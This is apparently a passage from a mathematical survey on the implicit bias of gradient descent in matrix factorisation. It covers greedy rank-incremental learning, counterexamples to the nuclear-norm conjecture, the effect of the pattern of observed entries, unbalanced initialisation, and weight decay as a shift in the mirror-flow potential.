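Li, Luo and Lyu describe the flow from a very small start as a sequence of stages that raise the rank one step at a time. Near X = 0 the gradient is almost constant. Let Q = −∇L(0), which is Σ yᵢAᵢ for the usual loss, and let γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … be its eigenvalues. Then dU/dt ≈ 2QU, and if U starts at αI, the component of X along the k-th eigenvector of Q grows as

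α² exp(4γₖt).

This is a continuous version of power iteration, which finds the leading eigenvector of a matrix by multiplying a vector by the matrix again and again. The first component reaches size 1 at about t = ln(1/α)/(2γ₁). By then the second has only reached about

α^(2(1 − γ₂/γ₁)).

If γ₁ is larger than γ₂ and α is small enough, X is therefore close to rank one when it first becomes large. In the running example x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, Q is diag(2, 4), so the formula predicts that x₁ is about α when x₂ becomes large, which agrees with the exact solution.

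The linear approximation fails once X is no longer small. To see what can happen next, suppose that we observe every entry of a positive semidefinite matrix X*, so that L(X) = ½‖X − X*‖_F². If U starts at αI, X has the same eigenvectors as X* throughout, and each eigenvalue follows its own equation, dλᵢ/dt = 4λᵢ(λᵢ* − λᵢ). The solution is

λᵢ(t) = α²λᵢ* / (α² + (λᵢ* − α²) exp(−4λᵢ*t)).

For small α, each eigenvalue stays near zero until about t = ln(1/α)/(2λᵢ*) and then rises quickly to λᵢ*. If X* has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and α = 0.001, these rises happen at about t = 0.86 and t = 3.45. At t = 2, the eigenvalues of X are about 4.000 and 0.003, so X is close to the best rank-one approximation of X*, and it stays there until the second eigenvalue rises.

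If λᵢ* is zero, the formula becomes α²/(1 + 4α²t), which falls only as 1/t. *Direction–Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a proof that gradient descent cannot reduce the error faster than 1/t when the factor has more columns than necessary, but converges exponentially when it has exactly the right number. With a small initialisation, the slow components start at α² or less, so the slow convergence affects only the last digits.

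When we observe every entry there is only one solution, so the example shows the order of learning but not a preference among solutions. For general losses, Li, Luo and Lyu compare gradient flow with an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start with X = 0 and a factor that has no columns.
2. Compute ∇L(X). If −∇L(X) has no positive eigenvalue, stop.
3. Otherwise, let u be the unit eigenvector of −∇L(X) with the largest eigenvalue. Add √ε·u to the factor as a new column, where ε is very small.
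4. Run gradient descent on the whole factor until it reaches a stationary point, and return to step 2.

The stopping rule is correct because at a stationary point ∇L(X)X = 0. For a convex loss, every positive semidefinite Y then satisfies

L(Y) ≥ L(X) + ⟨∇L(X), Y − X⟩ = L(X) + ⟨∇L(X), Y⟩,

and the last term cannot be negative if ∇L(X) has no negative eigenvalue. If the rule does not apply, adding εuuᵀ to X lowers the loss by about ε times the largest eigenvalue of −∇L(X). Older greedy methods choose new directions in the same way, but some of them keep the old directions fixed and only adjust their coefficients. Here all columns continue to change.

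### What the theorems cover

For the first stage, Li, Luo and Lyu make these assumptions:

- The largest eigenvalue of −∇L(0) is positive and strictly larger than the second.
- The starting matrices X₀ shrink to zero without losing their component along the leading eigenvector u. That is, uᵀX₀u ≥ c‖X₀‖_F for some fixed c > 0.
- L is convex and analytic, as every quadratic loss is, and the greedy path stays bounded.

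Initialising at ever smaller multiples of a fixed full-rank positive semidefinite matrix satisfies the second condition. Under these assumptions, the greedy path converges to a rank-one matrix X̄₁. If X̄₁ minimises the loss over all positive semidefinite matrices, then the endpoint of gradient flow also approaches X̄₁ as the initialisation shrinks to zero.

If X̄₁ is not a minimiser, gradient flow passes close to it and then leaves, because when U is square almost no starting point leads to a stationary point that is not a global minimum. Li, Luo and Lyu prove that the flow also follows the greedy path when it leaves a later stationary point, but under stronger conditions. The point must be a local minimum among matrices of its rank, −∇L must have a unique leading eigenvalue there, and the flow must arrive with a large enough component along the corresponding eigenvector. They expect these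 conditions to hold in typical problems but do not prove it, so the full equivalence with the greedy algorithm is proved for the first stage but remains conditional for later ones.

In a test on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with about 30 per cent of its entries known, the path of gradient descent approached the greedy path as the initialisation shrank. The test used 20 random runs at each initialisation scale. In a similar problem with about 25 per cent of the entries known, the greedy algorithm recovered the matrix fully, but nuclear-norm minimisation did not.

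The initialisation may have to be extremely small. In the first problem the two leading eigenvalues of −∇L(0) were 6.23 and 5.41, so the second component is about (α²)^0.13 in size when the first becomes large. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.01 requires an α of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Li, Luo and Lyu found that a trajectory started from a small multiple of uuᵀ follows the limiting path much more closely than one from a random start of the same size, so the greedy algorithm can compute that path with less computation.

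### A counterexample to the 2017 conjecture

In the running example, the greedy algorithm first chooses the second coordinate, fits the measurement exactly at (0, 1), and stops. That solution also has the smallest nuclear norm of any that fits. To refute Gunasekar and colleagues' conjecture, Li, Luo and Lyu needed a problem in which the first stage also fits the data exactly, but with a larger nuclear norm than necessary.

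Their example is a symmetric 4 × 4 completion problem with rows

(?, ?, 1, R), (?, ?, R, ?), (1, R, ?, ?) and (R, ?, ?, ?),

where R is greater than 1 and question marks stand for unknown entries. To find the smallest nuclear norm, note that a positive semidefinite matrix M satisfies M₁₁ + M₄₄ ≥ 2M₁₄ = 2R and M₂₂ + M₃₃ ≥ 2M₂₃ = 2R. Its trace is therefore at least 4R. The matrix with rows

(R, 1, 1, R), (1, R, R, 1), (1, R, R, 1) and (R, 1, 1, R)

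reaches this bound and has rank 2. It is the only one that does, because equality forces the first and fourth rows of M to be the same, and likewise the second and third.

Gradient flow goes elsewhere. By symmetry, the leading eigenvector of −∇L(0) has the form (a, b, a, b), and the rank-one path keeps this form. Writing X = zzᵀ with z = (x, y, x, y), we can reduce the loss to

(x² − 1)² + 2(xy − R)².

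Its derivative with respect to y is zero only if x = 0 or xy = R. In the first case the other derivative forces y = 0, and in the second it forces x² = 1, so the only stationary points are (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R). The path cannot return to zero because the loss falls along it. It also cannot escape to infinity, because the loss keeps x² and xy bounded. If y were very large, x² would therefore be below 1, and there the flow reduces y² − x². The path must end at the rank-one matrix zzᵀ with z = (1, R, 1, R), which fits every known entry.

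The nuclear norm of this matrix is 2R² + 2, which is larger than 4R for every R > 1. With R = 2 the values are 10 and 8, and with R = 100 they are 20,002 and 400. The leading eigenvalue of −∇L(0) is unique, so by the first-stage theorem, the flow from α²X_init converges to this rank-one matrix as α goes to zero, for every full-rank X_init. This contradicts the conjecture, since the example satisfies all its hypotheses.

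A larger R makes the failure more dramatic, but seeing it then requires a smaller starting scale α. The two leading eigenvalues of −∇L(0) differ by exactly 1 for any R, while the first is about R + ½. With R = 2 they are 2.56 and 1.56, and at α = 0.001 the second component is only about 0.005 when the first becomes large. With R = 100, reducing the second component to 0.01 at that point requires an α of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. R = 2 is therefore the more relevant case at ordinary starting scales.

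The example reduces to a 2 × 2 completion problem with three known entries. The top right block of the matrix has rows (1, R) and (R, ?), and the rest of the pattern comes from stacking the factors of a product UVᵀ into a single factor. Filling the gap with 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm, and filling it with R² gives rank one.

### A problem in which every norm diverges

Suppose we divide the known entries of that block by R. They become 1/R, 1 and 1, and the value needed for rank one becomes R. As R grows, the first of these entries tends to zero and the rank-one completion runs off to infinity. Razin and Cohen studied the limiting problem in their 2020 paper *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. With the rows and columns reordered, the known entries are

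X₁₂ = X₂₁ = 1 and X₂₂ = 0,

and X₁₁ is unknown. Setting X₁₁ = 0 minimises both the Frobenius norm, at √2, and the nuclear norm, at 2.

Let X = UVᵀ with square factors that satisfy UᵀU = VᵀV, and suppose that X starts with a positive determinant. The determinant then stays positive, because its logarithm changes at a finite rate. An exact fit would have determinant −1, so the flow can never reach one. It can only approach zero loss. When X₁₂ and X₂₁ are close to 1, a positive determinant requires

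|X₁₁| > X₁₂X₂₁/|X₂₂|,

so X₁₁ goes to infinity as X₂₂ goes to zero, and every norm of X goes to infinity with it.

At the same time, X approaches rank one. Changing X₂₂ to X₁₂X₂₁/X₁₁, which lies between 0 and X₂₂, would make X singular. The smaller singular value is the distance from X to the nearest singular matrix, so it is at most |X₂₂|. For example, when X₂₂ is 0.01, the larger singular value is at least about 100 and the smaller is at most 0.01. Razin and Cohen concluded that low rank describes the bias better than any norm does.

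This example does not refute the 2017 conjecture, which assumes that the flow converges to a limit that fits the data, because here the flow does not converge for any α. In the symmetric model X = UUᵀ, no positive semidefinite matrix fits the data, so the conjecture's assumptions cannot hold. Razin and Cohen refute the broader claim that factorised training always ends at the fitting matrix that minimises some particular norm. Such a matrix exists for every norm, but the flow moves away from all of them. Their example does not rule out minimisation of a function other than a norm. Exact rank does not explain the outcome, because every completion has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2. An explanation based on rank needs a softer measure, such as the distance to the nearest rank-one matrix.

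The outcome also depends on the initialisation. If each factor has four columns and the flow starts from U = (αI, 0) and V = (0, αI), the product starts at zero and the stacked factor has full rank, as the conjecture requires. The first row of U and the second row of V then move only in the plane they span, and the other two rows move only in a perpendicular plane. So X₁₁ and X₂₂ stay at zero while X₁₂ and X₂₁ rise to 1, and the flow ends at the minimum nuclear norm.

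Despite this reply, the norm account does not hold in general. If X₂₂ is a small positive number instead of zero, a finite rank-one completion exists, and the problem becomes Li, Luo and Lyu's counterexample, which satisfies the conjecture's hypotheses.

### When the two accounts agree

These counterexamples have few measurements. With enough suitable ones, the result of Recht and colleagues applies, and the matrix of minimum nuclear norm also has minimum rank. The usual form of the condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

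(1 − δ)‖X‖_F² ≤ Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖_F²

for every X up to a given rank, with δ below 1. Suppose this holds up to rank 2r. If two matrices of rank at most r fit the data, their difference has rank at most 2r and all its measurements are zero, so the difference itself must be zero. At most one matrix of rank r or less can fit. If δ is small enough, this matrix also has the smallest nuclear norm.

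Li, Ma and Zhang (2018) and Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021) proved that, under this property, gradient descent on oversized factors recovers the low-rank matrix if the initialisation is small. Like the 2017 experiments with many measurements, these guarantees are consistent with both explanations. Wei and colleagues also cite later work that tracks the stages of recovery and finds the same sequential learning even when the factor has fewer columns than the true rank.

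Matrix completion never satisfies the restricted isometry property, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank one but all its measurements are zero. So for completion problems we have to look at which entries are observed.

### How the pattern of known entries decides

The known entries of the matrix define a graph with one point for each row and one for each column, where row i is joined to column j if Xᵢⱼ is known. In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang relate the bias of gradient descent on X = UVᵀ to whether this graph is connected. They ignore rows and columns without known entries. They also assume that the known entries are nonzero, which excludes Razin and Cohen's problem.

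Their simplest illustration adds one entry at a time to a 3 × 3 matrix:

| Known entries, by row | Graph | Result from a small start |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Disconnected | Neither minimum rank nor minimum nuclear norm |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Disconnected, each part fully known | Minimum nuclear norm, not minimum rank |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | Connected | Minimum rank, not minimum nuclear norm |

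The gradient with respect to row i of U involves only the rows of V that a known entry joins to row i, so if the graph is disconnected, each connected part trains as a separate problem. In the first matrix of the table, filling the missing entry of the upper left block with 6 gives the block rank one and nuclear norm √50, or about 7.07. Filling it with 1 gives the block its smallest nuclear norm, which is 5. Training each part separately favours rank one within the block, but does not make the block and the entry 5 fit together in a rank-one matrix. It therefore minimises neither the nuclear norm nor the rank of the whole matrix.

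If every part is fully known, the data determine the rank of each part, and we can explain why the nuclear norm is minimised. Gradient flow preserves the difference UₖᵀUₖ − VₖᵀVₖ for the factor rows of each part k. With a vanishing start this difference is zero, so ½(‖Uₖ‖² + ‖Vₖ‖²) equals the nuclear norm of the known block. Summing over the parts shows that the nuclear norm of X is at most the sum of the nuclear norms of the blocks. No completion can have a nuclear norm below this sum, so X reaches the minimum. Bai, Zhao and Zhang prove this for full-rank starts, assuming that the limit exists and fits the data. Their result goes beyond the commuting theorem, because entries in a fully known block share rows and columns.

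One of their experiments shows why the rank stays too high. The four corners of a 3 × 3 matrix are 1, 3, 3 and 9, its centre is 5, and the other four entries are unknown. Training first fits the corners with a rank-one matrix and later fits the centre. At the end, the factor rows for the corners all point along one unit vector, a, and those for the centre point along another, b. The unknown entries are therefore √5 a·b or 3√5 a·b. The matrix has rank one only if a and b are parallel, which almost never happens from a random start. All these completions have nuclear norm 15, the smallest possible, so the nuclear norm does not determine which one training reaches.

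The greedy algorithm sets the unknown entries in this example to zero. Small random starts gave values that varied from run to run, even as the starts shrank. The two differ because the first stationary point, with the corners fitted and zeros elsewhere, is not a local minimum among rank-one matrices. Changing the second entry of the rank-one factor would reduce the error at the centre. One of the conditions for the later greedy stages therefore fails.

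The evidence for connected patterns is mainly experimental. Bai, Zhao and Zhang trained on every pattern of known entries in a 3 × 3 matrix, and the result had the lowest possible rank whenever the pattern was connected. They found the same in random 4 × 4 problems with true ranks from 1 to 3. In a 4 × 4 matrix with a single unknown entry, which has rank 3 only if that entry is 1.2, the fourth singular value shrank steadily as they reduced the starting scale. Their theorem on minimum rank assumes that training reaches the best fit at each rank before moving to the next, but they do not prove that a connected pattern guarantees this.

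They also tried to recover 100 random rank-one 10 × 10 matrices from 19 entries each. The error was small for two connected patterns and much larger for a disconnected one. But we can learn little about the bias of training from this comparison. In a rank-one matrix Xᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ, each known nonzero entry fixes one factor once we know the other, so a connected pattern determines the whole matrix. If the pattern is disconnected, we can rescale one part relative to another without changing any known entry, so no method could identify the true matrix from the data.

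The counterexample to the 2017 conjecture fits this pattern. It is a 2 × 2 problem with three known entries, so it is connected, and training finds the rank-one completion. Large sets of film ratings are also likely to be connected, since popular films link many users, so the low-rank account is usually more relevant to them.

### Rank also rises in steps under the entropy flow

The von Neumann entropy flow also learns one rank at a time, so this behaviour is not unique to factorisation. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien compared it with the flow of UUᵀ on four random problems, using 10 × 10 matrices, 20 random measurements and X starting at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ times the identity. Both flows increased the rank one step at a time, but they could pause at different matrices and activate the eigenvalues in a different order. The factorised flow paused for longer and then changed abruptly, while the entropy flow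 changed more gradually.

The two means explain much of this. For an off-diagonal entry of the gradient that links an eigenvalue of 1 to one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the logarithmic mean is about 0.0043, so the factorised flow responds about 115 times faster than the entropy flow. It quickly rotates its eigenvectors until the off-diagonal gradient vanishes, then stays at a stationary point until the next eigenvalue grows. In the entropy flow, the rotation takes about as long as the next eigenvalue takes to appear. The eigenvectors are still moving at that point, so the new eigenvalue can grow in a different direction or at a different time than in the factorised flow.

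In a diagonal problem nothing rotates, so this difference disappears. That is a good reason to be cautious about applying diagonal results to matrix factorisation, as Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien advise.

The final solutions can differ too. Wu and Rebeschini proved that mirror descent with the entropy potential approaches the minimum nuclear norm for any measurements. On the 4 × 4 counterexample with R = 2, it therefore approaches the rank-two matrix with nuclear norm 8 as the initialisation shrinks to zero, while the factorised flow from the same initialisation approaches the rank-one matrix with nuclear norm 10.

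## Unequal factors and weight decay

So far, both factors have started at the same size, and their scale α has set the bias. When X is a product of two separate factors, one can also start larger than the other. A large difference in size moves the bias towards low Frobenius norm, even if the product starts at zero. Weight decay steadily shrinks all the parameters during training, which also shrinks this difference and moves the bias back towards low nuclear norm.

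### A product of two numbers

Let x = mw, and write g for L′(x). As in the earlier example x = uv, gradient flow keeps δ = m² − w² at its starting value, because both squares change at the rate −2gmw. Since (m² + w²)² = δ² + 4x², x responds to the gradient with strength m² + w² = √(δ² + 4x²), so

dx/dt = −√(δ² + 4x²) g.

For nonzero δ, x therefore follows a mirror flow whose potential has second derivative 1/√(δ² + 4x²). Integrating twice gives

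R(x) = ½[x arcsinh(2x/|δ|) − ½√(4x² + δ²) + ½|δ|].

This is the hyperbolic entropy again. For x = u² − v² the response to the gradient was 4√(x² + 4α⁴), which equals 2√(16α⁴ + 4x²). The two responses agree, apart from a factor of 2 in speed, if |δ| = 4α². An unequal start therefore acts like a start at the scale

α = √|δ|/2.

With several coordinates, each has its own δ, and the total potential is the sum of their potentials. In the running example x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, suppose every w starts at 0, so the product x also starts at 0. If every m starts at 2, then δ = 4 and the effective α is 1, so training ends at (0.394, 0.803), close to the minimum-Frobenius solution. If every m starts at 0.2, the effective α is 0.1 and training ends at (0.097, 0.952).

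Large factors do not have this effect if they are equal. If every m and w starts at 1, δ is zero and x follows the path of x = u² from (1, 1), at half the speed. It ends at (0.781, 0.610), as UUᵀ does from α = 1. An equal start also keeps x from changing sign, because the response 2|x| is zero at x = 0.

### Two matrix factors

For X = UVᵀ, write G for ∇L(X). Gradient flow is dU/dt = −GV and dV/dt = −GᵀU, so

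d(UᵀU)/dt = −(VᵀGᵀU + UᵀGV) = d(VᵀV)/dt.

The imbalance C = UᵀU − VᵀV therefore stays constant. This holds for every loss and every set of measurements.

The simplest unequal start has C = δI with δ > 0. Let X be n × p, and let U start at √δ times the n × n identity and V at zero. If we multiply UᵀU − VᵀV = δI by U on the left and Uᵀ on the right, we get (UUᵀ)² − XXᵀ = δUUᵀ. Completing the square gives

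UUᵀ = (δ/2)I + √(XXᵀ + (δ²/4)I).

The same steps with V and Vᵀ give VVᵀ = −(δ/2)I + √(XᵀX + (δ²/4)I). Inserting both into dX/dt = −(UUᵀG + GVVᵀ) leaves

dX/dt = −√(XXᵀ + (δ²/4)I) G − G √(XᵀX + (δ²/4)I).

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, derive this equation for networks with two linear layers. It determines the motion of X from X alone, which is not possible for UVᵀ in general. In the bases of left and right singular vectors of X, the (i, j) entry of the velocity is

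−½(√(δ² + 4σᵢ²) + √(δ² + 4σⱼ²)) Gᵢⱼ.

The diagonal entries respond to the gradient exactly as x = mw does, so each singular value follows the hyperbolic-entropy flow. Kunin and colleagues warn that this does not identify the final solution, because the singular vectors also rotate. An arithmetic mean again appears off the diagonal, and the averaging argument that ruled out a potential for UUᵀ also rules one out here.

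*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita et al., 2024) shows that, under a common random initialisation, C approaches δI as the layers widen. Each entry of C converges to the corresponding entry of δI, but the eigenvalues of C approach δ only if the factors have many more rows than columns.

### The Frobenius end

For large δ, all the factors ½(√(δ² + 4σᵢ²) + √(δ² + 4σⱼ²)) are close to δ, so the flow is nearly gradient flow on the entries of X, run δ times faster. With time measured in units of 1/δ, the velocity is −G plus an error of at most (2K²/δ²)‖G‖_F, as long as the singular values of X stay below some bound K. For the squared loss, G is a combination of the measurement matrices and shrinks exponentially, provided that some X fits the data, so the errors add up to a total of order 1/δ². Only these errors can move X out of the span of the measurement matrices, so X ends within order 1/δ²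 of the minimum-Frobenius solution.

A small δ does not always give the minimum nuclear norm. Take the 2 × 2 completion problem with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), which is the basis of the counterexample to the 2017 conjecture. The missing entry is 0 in the minimum-Frobenius solution, 1 in the minimum-nuclear-norm solution and 4 in the rank-one solution. For large δ, gradient flow fills in a value near 0. As δ goes to zero, the first-stage theorem of Li, Luo and Lyu applies and the value approaches 4. The final value varies continuously with δ, so it passes through 1 as δ shrinks. The nuclear norm falls from 4.12 to 4 and then rises to 5.

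### When the large factor is thin

Now suppose that U is large but has fewer columns than rows, and V starts at zero. If U has size κ, V only has to reach a size of order 1/κ to fit the data. This takes time of order 1/κ², during which U moves by only about 1/κ³. Training therefore effectively fits V in the linear model X = UVᵀ with U fixed, and it finds the smallest V that fits. If the columns of U are orthogonal and equally long, the resulting X has the smallest Frobenius norm among fitting matrices whose columns lie in the column space of U. Otherwise, X minimises a weighted Frobenius norm over the same matrices.

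The running example shows how much this restriction can matter. Treat x as a 2 × 1 matrix and let x = aw, where a is a number and w a vector. Start a just above zero and w at (κ, 0). The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so the part of w perpendicular to (1, 2) never changes. Together with the constant ‖w‖² − a² = κ², this determines the solution through the equation

a²(a² + κ²/5) = 0.8.

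With κ = 10, training ends at (1.998, 0.001), almost exactly along the starting direction of w. With κ = 1 it ends at (1.116, 0.442), and with κ = 0.1 at (0.476, 0.762). In this model, a smaller initialisation brings the solution closer to the minimum-Frobenius point (0.4, 0.8) because w can turn towards (1, 2) before x becomes large.

Kunin and colleagues give the potential for this single-column model, extending a result by Azulay and colleagues to both signs of the imbalance. Let r be the length of x and write δ for a² − ‖w‖², so that a large w makes δ negative. If x never reaches zero and training fits the data, the solution minimises

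⅓(√(δ² + 4r²) − 2δ) √(√(δ² + 4r²) + δ) − √(√(δ² + 4r₀²) − δ) ⟨x₀/r₀, x⟩,

where x₀ is the starting point and r₀ its length. The flow follows a mirror flow at a speed that depends on position. The last term favours the starting direction. As x₀ shrinks to zero, this term disappears if δ is zero or positive, but its coefficient tends to √(2|δ|) if δ is negative.

For factors with several columns, Kunin and colleagues prove that a very large U makes training use a fixed kernel if the columns of some solution lie in the span of U's starting columns. For a very large V, the corresponding condition is that the rows of some solution lie in the span of V's starting columns. If X has more rows than columns, V may therefore have enough columns to meet its condition when U does not. If no solution meets the condition, training first gets as close as it can within the starting span, then slowly rotates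 the large factor. For a single column and fully informative data, the first phase takes time of order 1/|δ| and the rotation takes time of order |δ|, so with |δ| = 100 the rotation takes about 10,000 times longer.

### Different paths to the same solution

Some exact results on unequal factors concern problems in which imbalance cannot change the final solution. Dominé and colleagues solve the flow for C = δI when the inputs are whitened, meaning that their covariance is the identity. The loss is then equivalent to observing every entry of a target matrix. If X also starts with the singular vectors of the target, each singular value σ moves towards its target σ* according to

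dσ/dt = √(δ² + 4σ²) (σ* − σ).

For large |δ|, the error shrinks as exp(−|δ|t) for every singular value. For small |δ|, the singular values rise one after another, as they did for UUᵀ from a small start. Suppose the targets are 4 and 1 and X starts at zero. With δ = 100, both singular values are halfway to their targets at t = 0.007. With δ = 0.01, the larger is halfway at about t = 0.92 and the smaller at about t = 3.00. Training ends at the target in both cases.

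In *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, Varre, Vladarean and colleagues (2023) study regression with fewer data points than input dimensions, where many matrices fit the data. They start the first layer U with orthogonal rows of equal length √δ and the second layer V at zero, and prove that X converges to the solution with the lowest Frobenius norm for every δ > 0.

We can see why from the equation for dX/dt. If the rows of a matrix Z are the inputs, the loss is ½‖ZX − Y‖_F² and the columns of G lie in the span of the inputs. When the columns of X also lie in this span, so do those of dX/dt. X starts at zero, so its columns stay in the span, and the only solution whose columns lie there is the one with minimum Frobenius norm.

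The minimum-Frobenius solution X̂ also has the minimum nuclear norm. Any other solution is X̂ + N, where the columns of N are perpendicular to every input. Then (X̂ + N)ᵀ(X̂ + N) = X̂ᵀX̂ + NᵀN, so adding N cannot reduce any singular value. Regression of this kind therefore cannot show a shift between the two norms, so the theorem of Varre and colleagues does not contradict one.

The scale does change the first layer. Its singular values end at √(√(σᵢ² + δ²/4) + δ/2), where the σᵢ are the singular values of X̂, padded with zeros. When δ is small, the first layer therefore ends with only as many large singular values as X̂ has nonzero ones. Varre and colleagues checked this with five data points in ten dimensions, three outputs and 200 hidden units. Only three singular values of the first layer were significant at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with all ten at δ = 2.

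When a network has a single output, X is a vector, so its Frobenius and nuclear norms are equal. If x = Uv in the running example, with U starting at κI and v at zero, training ends at (0.4, 0.8) for every κ. If instead x = mw in each coordinate, training on the same measurement can end anywhere from (0.4, 0.8) to (0, 1). In that case the relevant matrix is diag(x), whose two norms differ.

### Weight decay balances the factors

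Suppose that we add the penalty (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) to the loss, where λ may vary over time. The flow becomes dU/dt = −GV − λU and dV/dt = −GᵀU − λV. The terms with G still cancel in the derivative of the imbalance, which leaves dC/dt = −2λC. Writing Λ(t) for the total decay so far, the integral of λ from 0 to t, we get

C(t) = C(0) exp(−2Λ(t)).

This brings the penalty closer to a nuclear-norm penalty on X. If X is square and C = δI, the formulas for UUᵀ and VVᵀ give

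½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) = ½ Σᵢ √(δ² + 4σᵢ²).

This exceeds the nuclear norm by at most |δ|/2 for each singular value. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that, for any starting imbalance, the gap between the loss with the penalty on U and V and the loss with the penalty λ‖X‖_* shrinks exponentially fast, as long as the factors stay bounded. They also prove that a pair (U, V) is a local minimum of the first loss if and only if UᵀU = VᵀV and UVᵀ is a local minimum of the second among matrices whose rank the factors allow.

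Suppose we observe every entry of a target X* with singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and use the loss ½‖X − X*‖_F². With λ = 0.4, the penalty on the factors subtracts 0.4 from each singular value, with a minimum of zero. This gives 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the rank falls to three. If we instead train the entries of X directly with the penalty (λ/2)‖X‖_F², each singular value is divided by 1.4 and the rank stays at five.

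### Weight decay in attention layers

In each attention head of a transformer, the query and key matrices multiply each other, and so do the value and output-projection matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues varied the weight decay on these matrices while keeping it fixed elsewhere. They used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from its adaptive gradient steps, so the theorems about gradient flow do not directly cover the experiments.

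They trained language models of 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. To measure rank, they counted how many of the largest singular values were needed to reach 95 per cent of the nuclear norm, then divided by the total number of singular values. For both matrix products, this fraction fell markedly as weight decay increased. It also fell in a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet image collection.

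The lower rank did not always improve predictions. With a decay of 0.1 on the other main layers, the test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 without decay on attention, 11.67 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25. Decay on the other layers had a larger effect, as raising it from 0 to 0.25 lowered the perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52 when the decay on attention was 0.1.

Kobayashi and colleagues also examined the published 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2. The factors in its attention heads were nearly balanced, and ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) almost equalled the nuclear norm of the product. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that weight decay was the cause. Random factors of equal scale with many more rows than columns start out close to balanced, and gradient flow would keep them that way even without decay. Their small experiment on a memory task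 is more informative, because the imbalance shrank during training, and it shrank faster with stronger decay.

### Decay that stops before the end

With constant decay, training balances the loss against the penalty and does not fit the data exactly. If we switch the decay off, training can fit the data, but the parameters keep the effect of the earlier decay.

For x = u² − v² we can calculate this effect exactly. With the penalty (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), and μᵢ again standing for minus the time integral of gᵢ, the solutions are

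uᵢ = α exp(2μᵢ − Λ) and vᵢ = α exp(−2μᵢ − Λ),

so that

xᵢ = 2α² exp(−2Λ) sinh(4μᵢ).

This is the earlier solution with α exp(−Λ) in place of α. The vector μ is still a combination of the measurement vectors, including the part that accumulates while the decay is on. So if the decay stops and x then converges to a solution, the KKT conditions give the same solution that training without decay would reach from the scale α exp(−Λ).

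In the running example, let every u and v start at 1. If we apply a total decay of ln 10 and then switch it off, the effective scale is exactly 0.1, and training ends at (0.097, 0.952) instead of the (0.394, 0.803) it reaches without decay. The result is the same whether λ is 1 for 2.3 units of time or 0.1 for 23. If λ stays at 0.1 throughout, training ends at (0, 0.9875), which lies on the axis but gives a measurement of 1.975, slightly below the target of 2.

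### A potential that changes over time

Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, generalise this calculation. Their idea is to treat the penalty as an extra output of the model. If H(θ) is the penalty, the model has outputs X and y = H(θ), and the loss is L(X) + λy. Li and colleagues' theorem on commuting parameterisations allows the loss to change over time, so it gives a potential R(X, y) if the extended parameterisation is regular and commuting. The mirror flow for y is then simply ∂R/∂y = −Λ. We can solve this for y and substitute the result into ∂R/∂X, which gives a potential R_Λ for X alone, with

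d/dt ∇R_Λ(X) = −∇L(X).

If the decay stops and training converges to a solution of a linear problem, that solution minimises R_Λ for the final value of Λ.

The condition is easy to check for quadratic forms and ordinary weight decay. There H(θ) = ½‖θ‖², whose matrix is the identity and commutes with everything, so only the matrices of the parameterisation have to commute. Decay then multiplies the earlier function Q(μ) by exp(−2Λ), and taking the convex conjugate gives

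R_Λ(X) = exp(−2Λ) R(exp(2Λ) X).

So decay keeps the potential but evaluates it at a larger multiple of X, where the hyperbolic entropy is closer to the ℓ1 norm.

For x = u² − v² with any positive starting values u₀ and v₀, the formula becomes

R_Λ(x) = ¼ Σᵢ [xᵢ arcsinh(xᵢ/Aᵢ) − √(xᵢ² + Aᵢ²) − xᵢ ln(u₀ᵢ/v₀ᵢ)],

where Aᵢ = 2 exp(−2Λ) u₀ᵢv₀ᵢ. Jacobs and colleagues print this formula for x = mw, with u₀ = (m₀ + w₀)/√2 and v₀ = (m₀ − w₀)/√2. Those definitions make mw equal to half of u² − v², so the factor in front should be ½ instead of ¼, and Aᵢ should be exp(−2Λ)u₀ᵢv₀ᵢ, which is exp(−2Λ)|δᵢ|/2. The factor in front does not affect the minimiser. Doubling A does, by as much as removing a total decay of ½ ln 2, or about 0.35.

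Jacobs and colleagues describe three effects of regularisation on the potential:

- **Position.** The minimum of the potential moves towards zero. For quadratic forms with weight decay it moves from x(0) to exp(−2Λ)x(0).
- **Type.** The shape of the potential changes, here from the squared ℓ2 norm towards the ℓ1 norm, because A shrinks.
- **Range.** The set of values that ∇R can take shrinks, which may put some solutions out of reach.

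They illustrate the change in range with x = u^(2k) − v^(2k) for k > 1. Ordinary weight decay does not commute with this parameterisation, so they penalise u^(2k) + v^(2k) instead. But solving the flow directly gives the opposite result. For k = 2 and a start at u = v = 1,

1/u² = 1 + 8(Λ − μ) and 1/v² = 1 + 8(Λ + μ).

Both sides must stay positive, so μ lies between −(Λ + ⅛) and Λ + ⅛. This interval widens as Λ grows, whereas the paper's formula makes it narrower. In the paper's experiments on images of faces, the norm of the solution stopped changing earlier for larger k, but a shrinking range cannot explain this.

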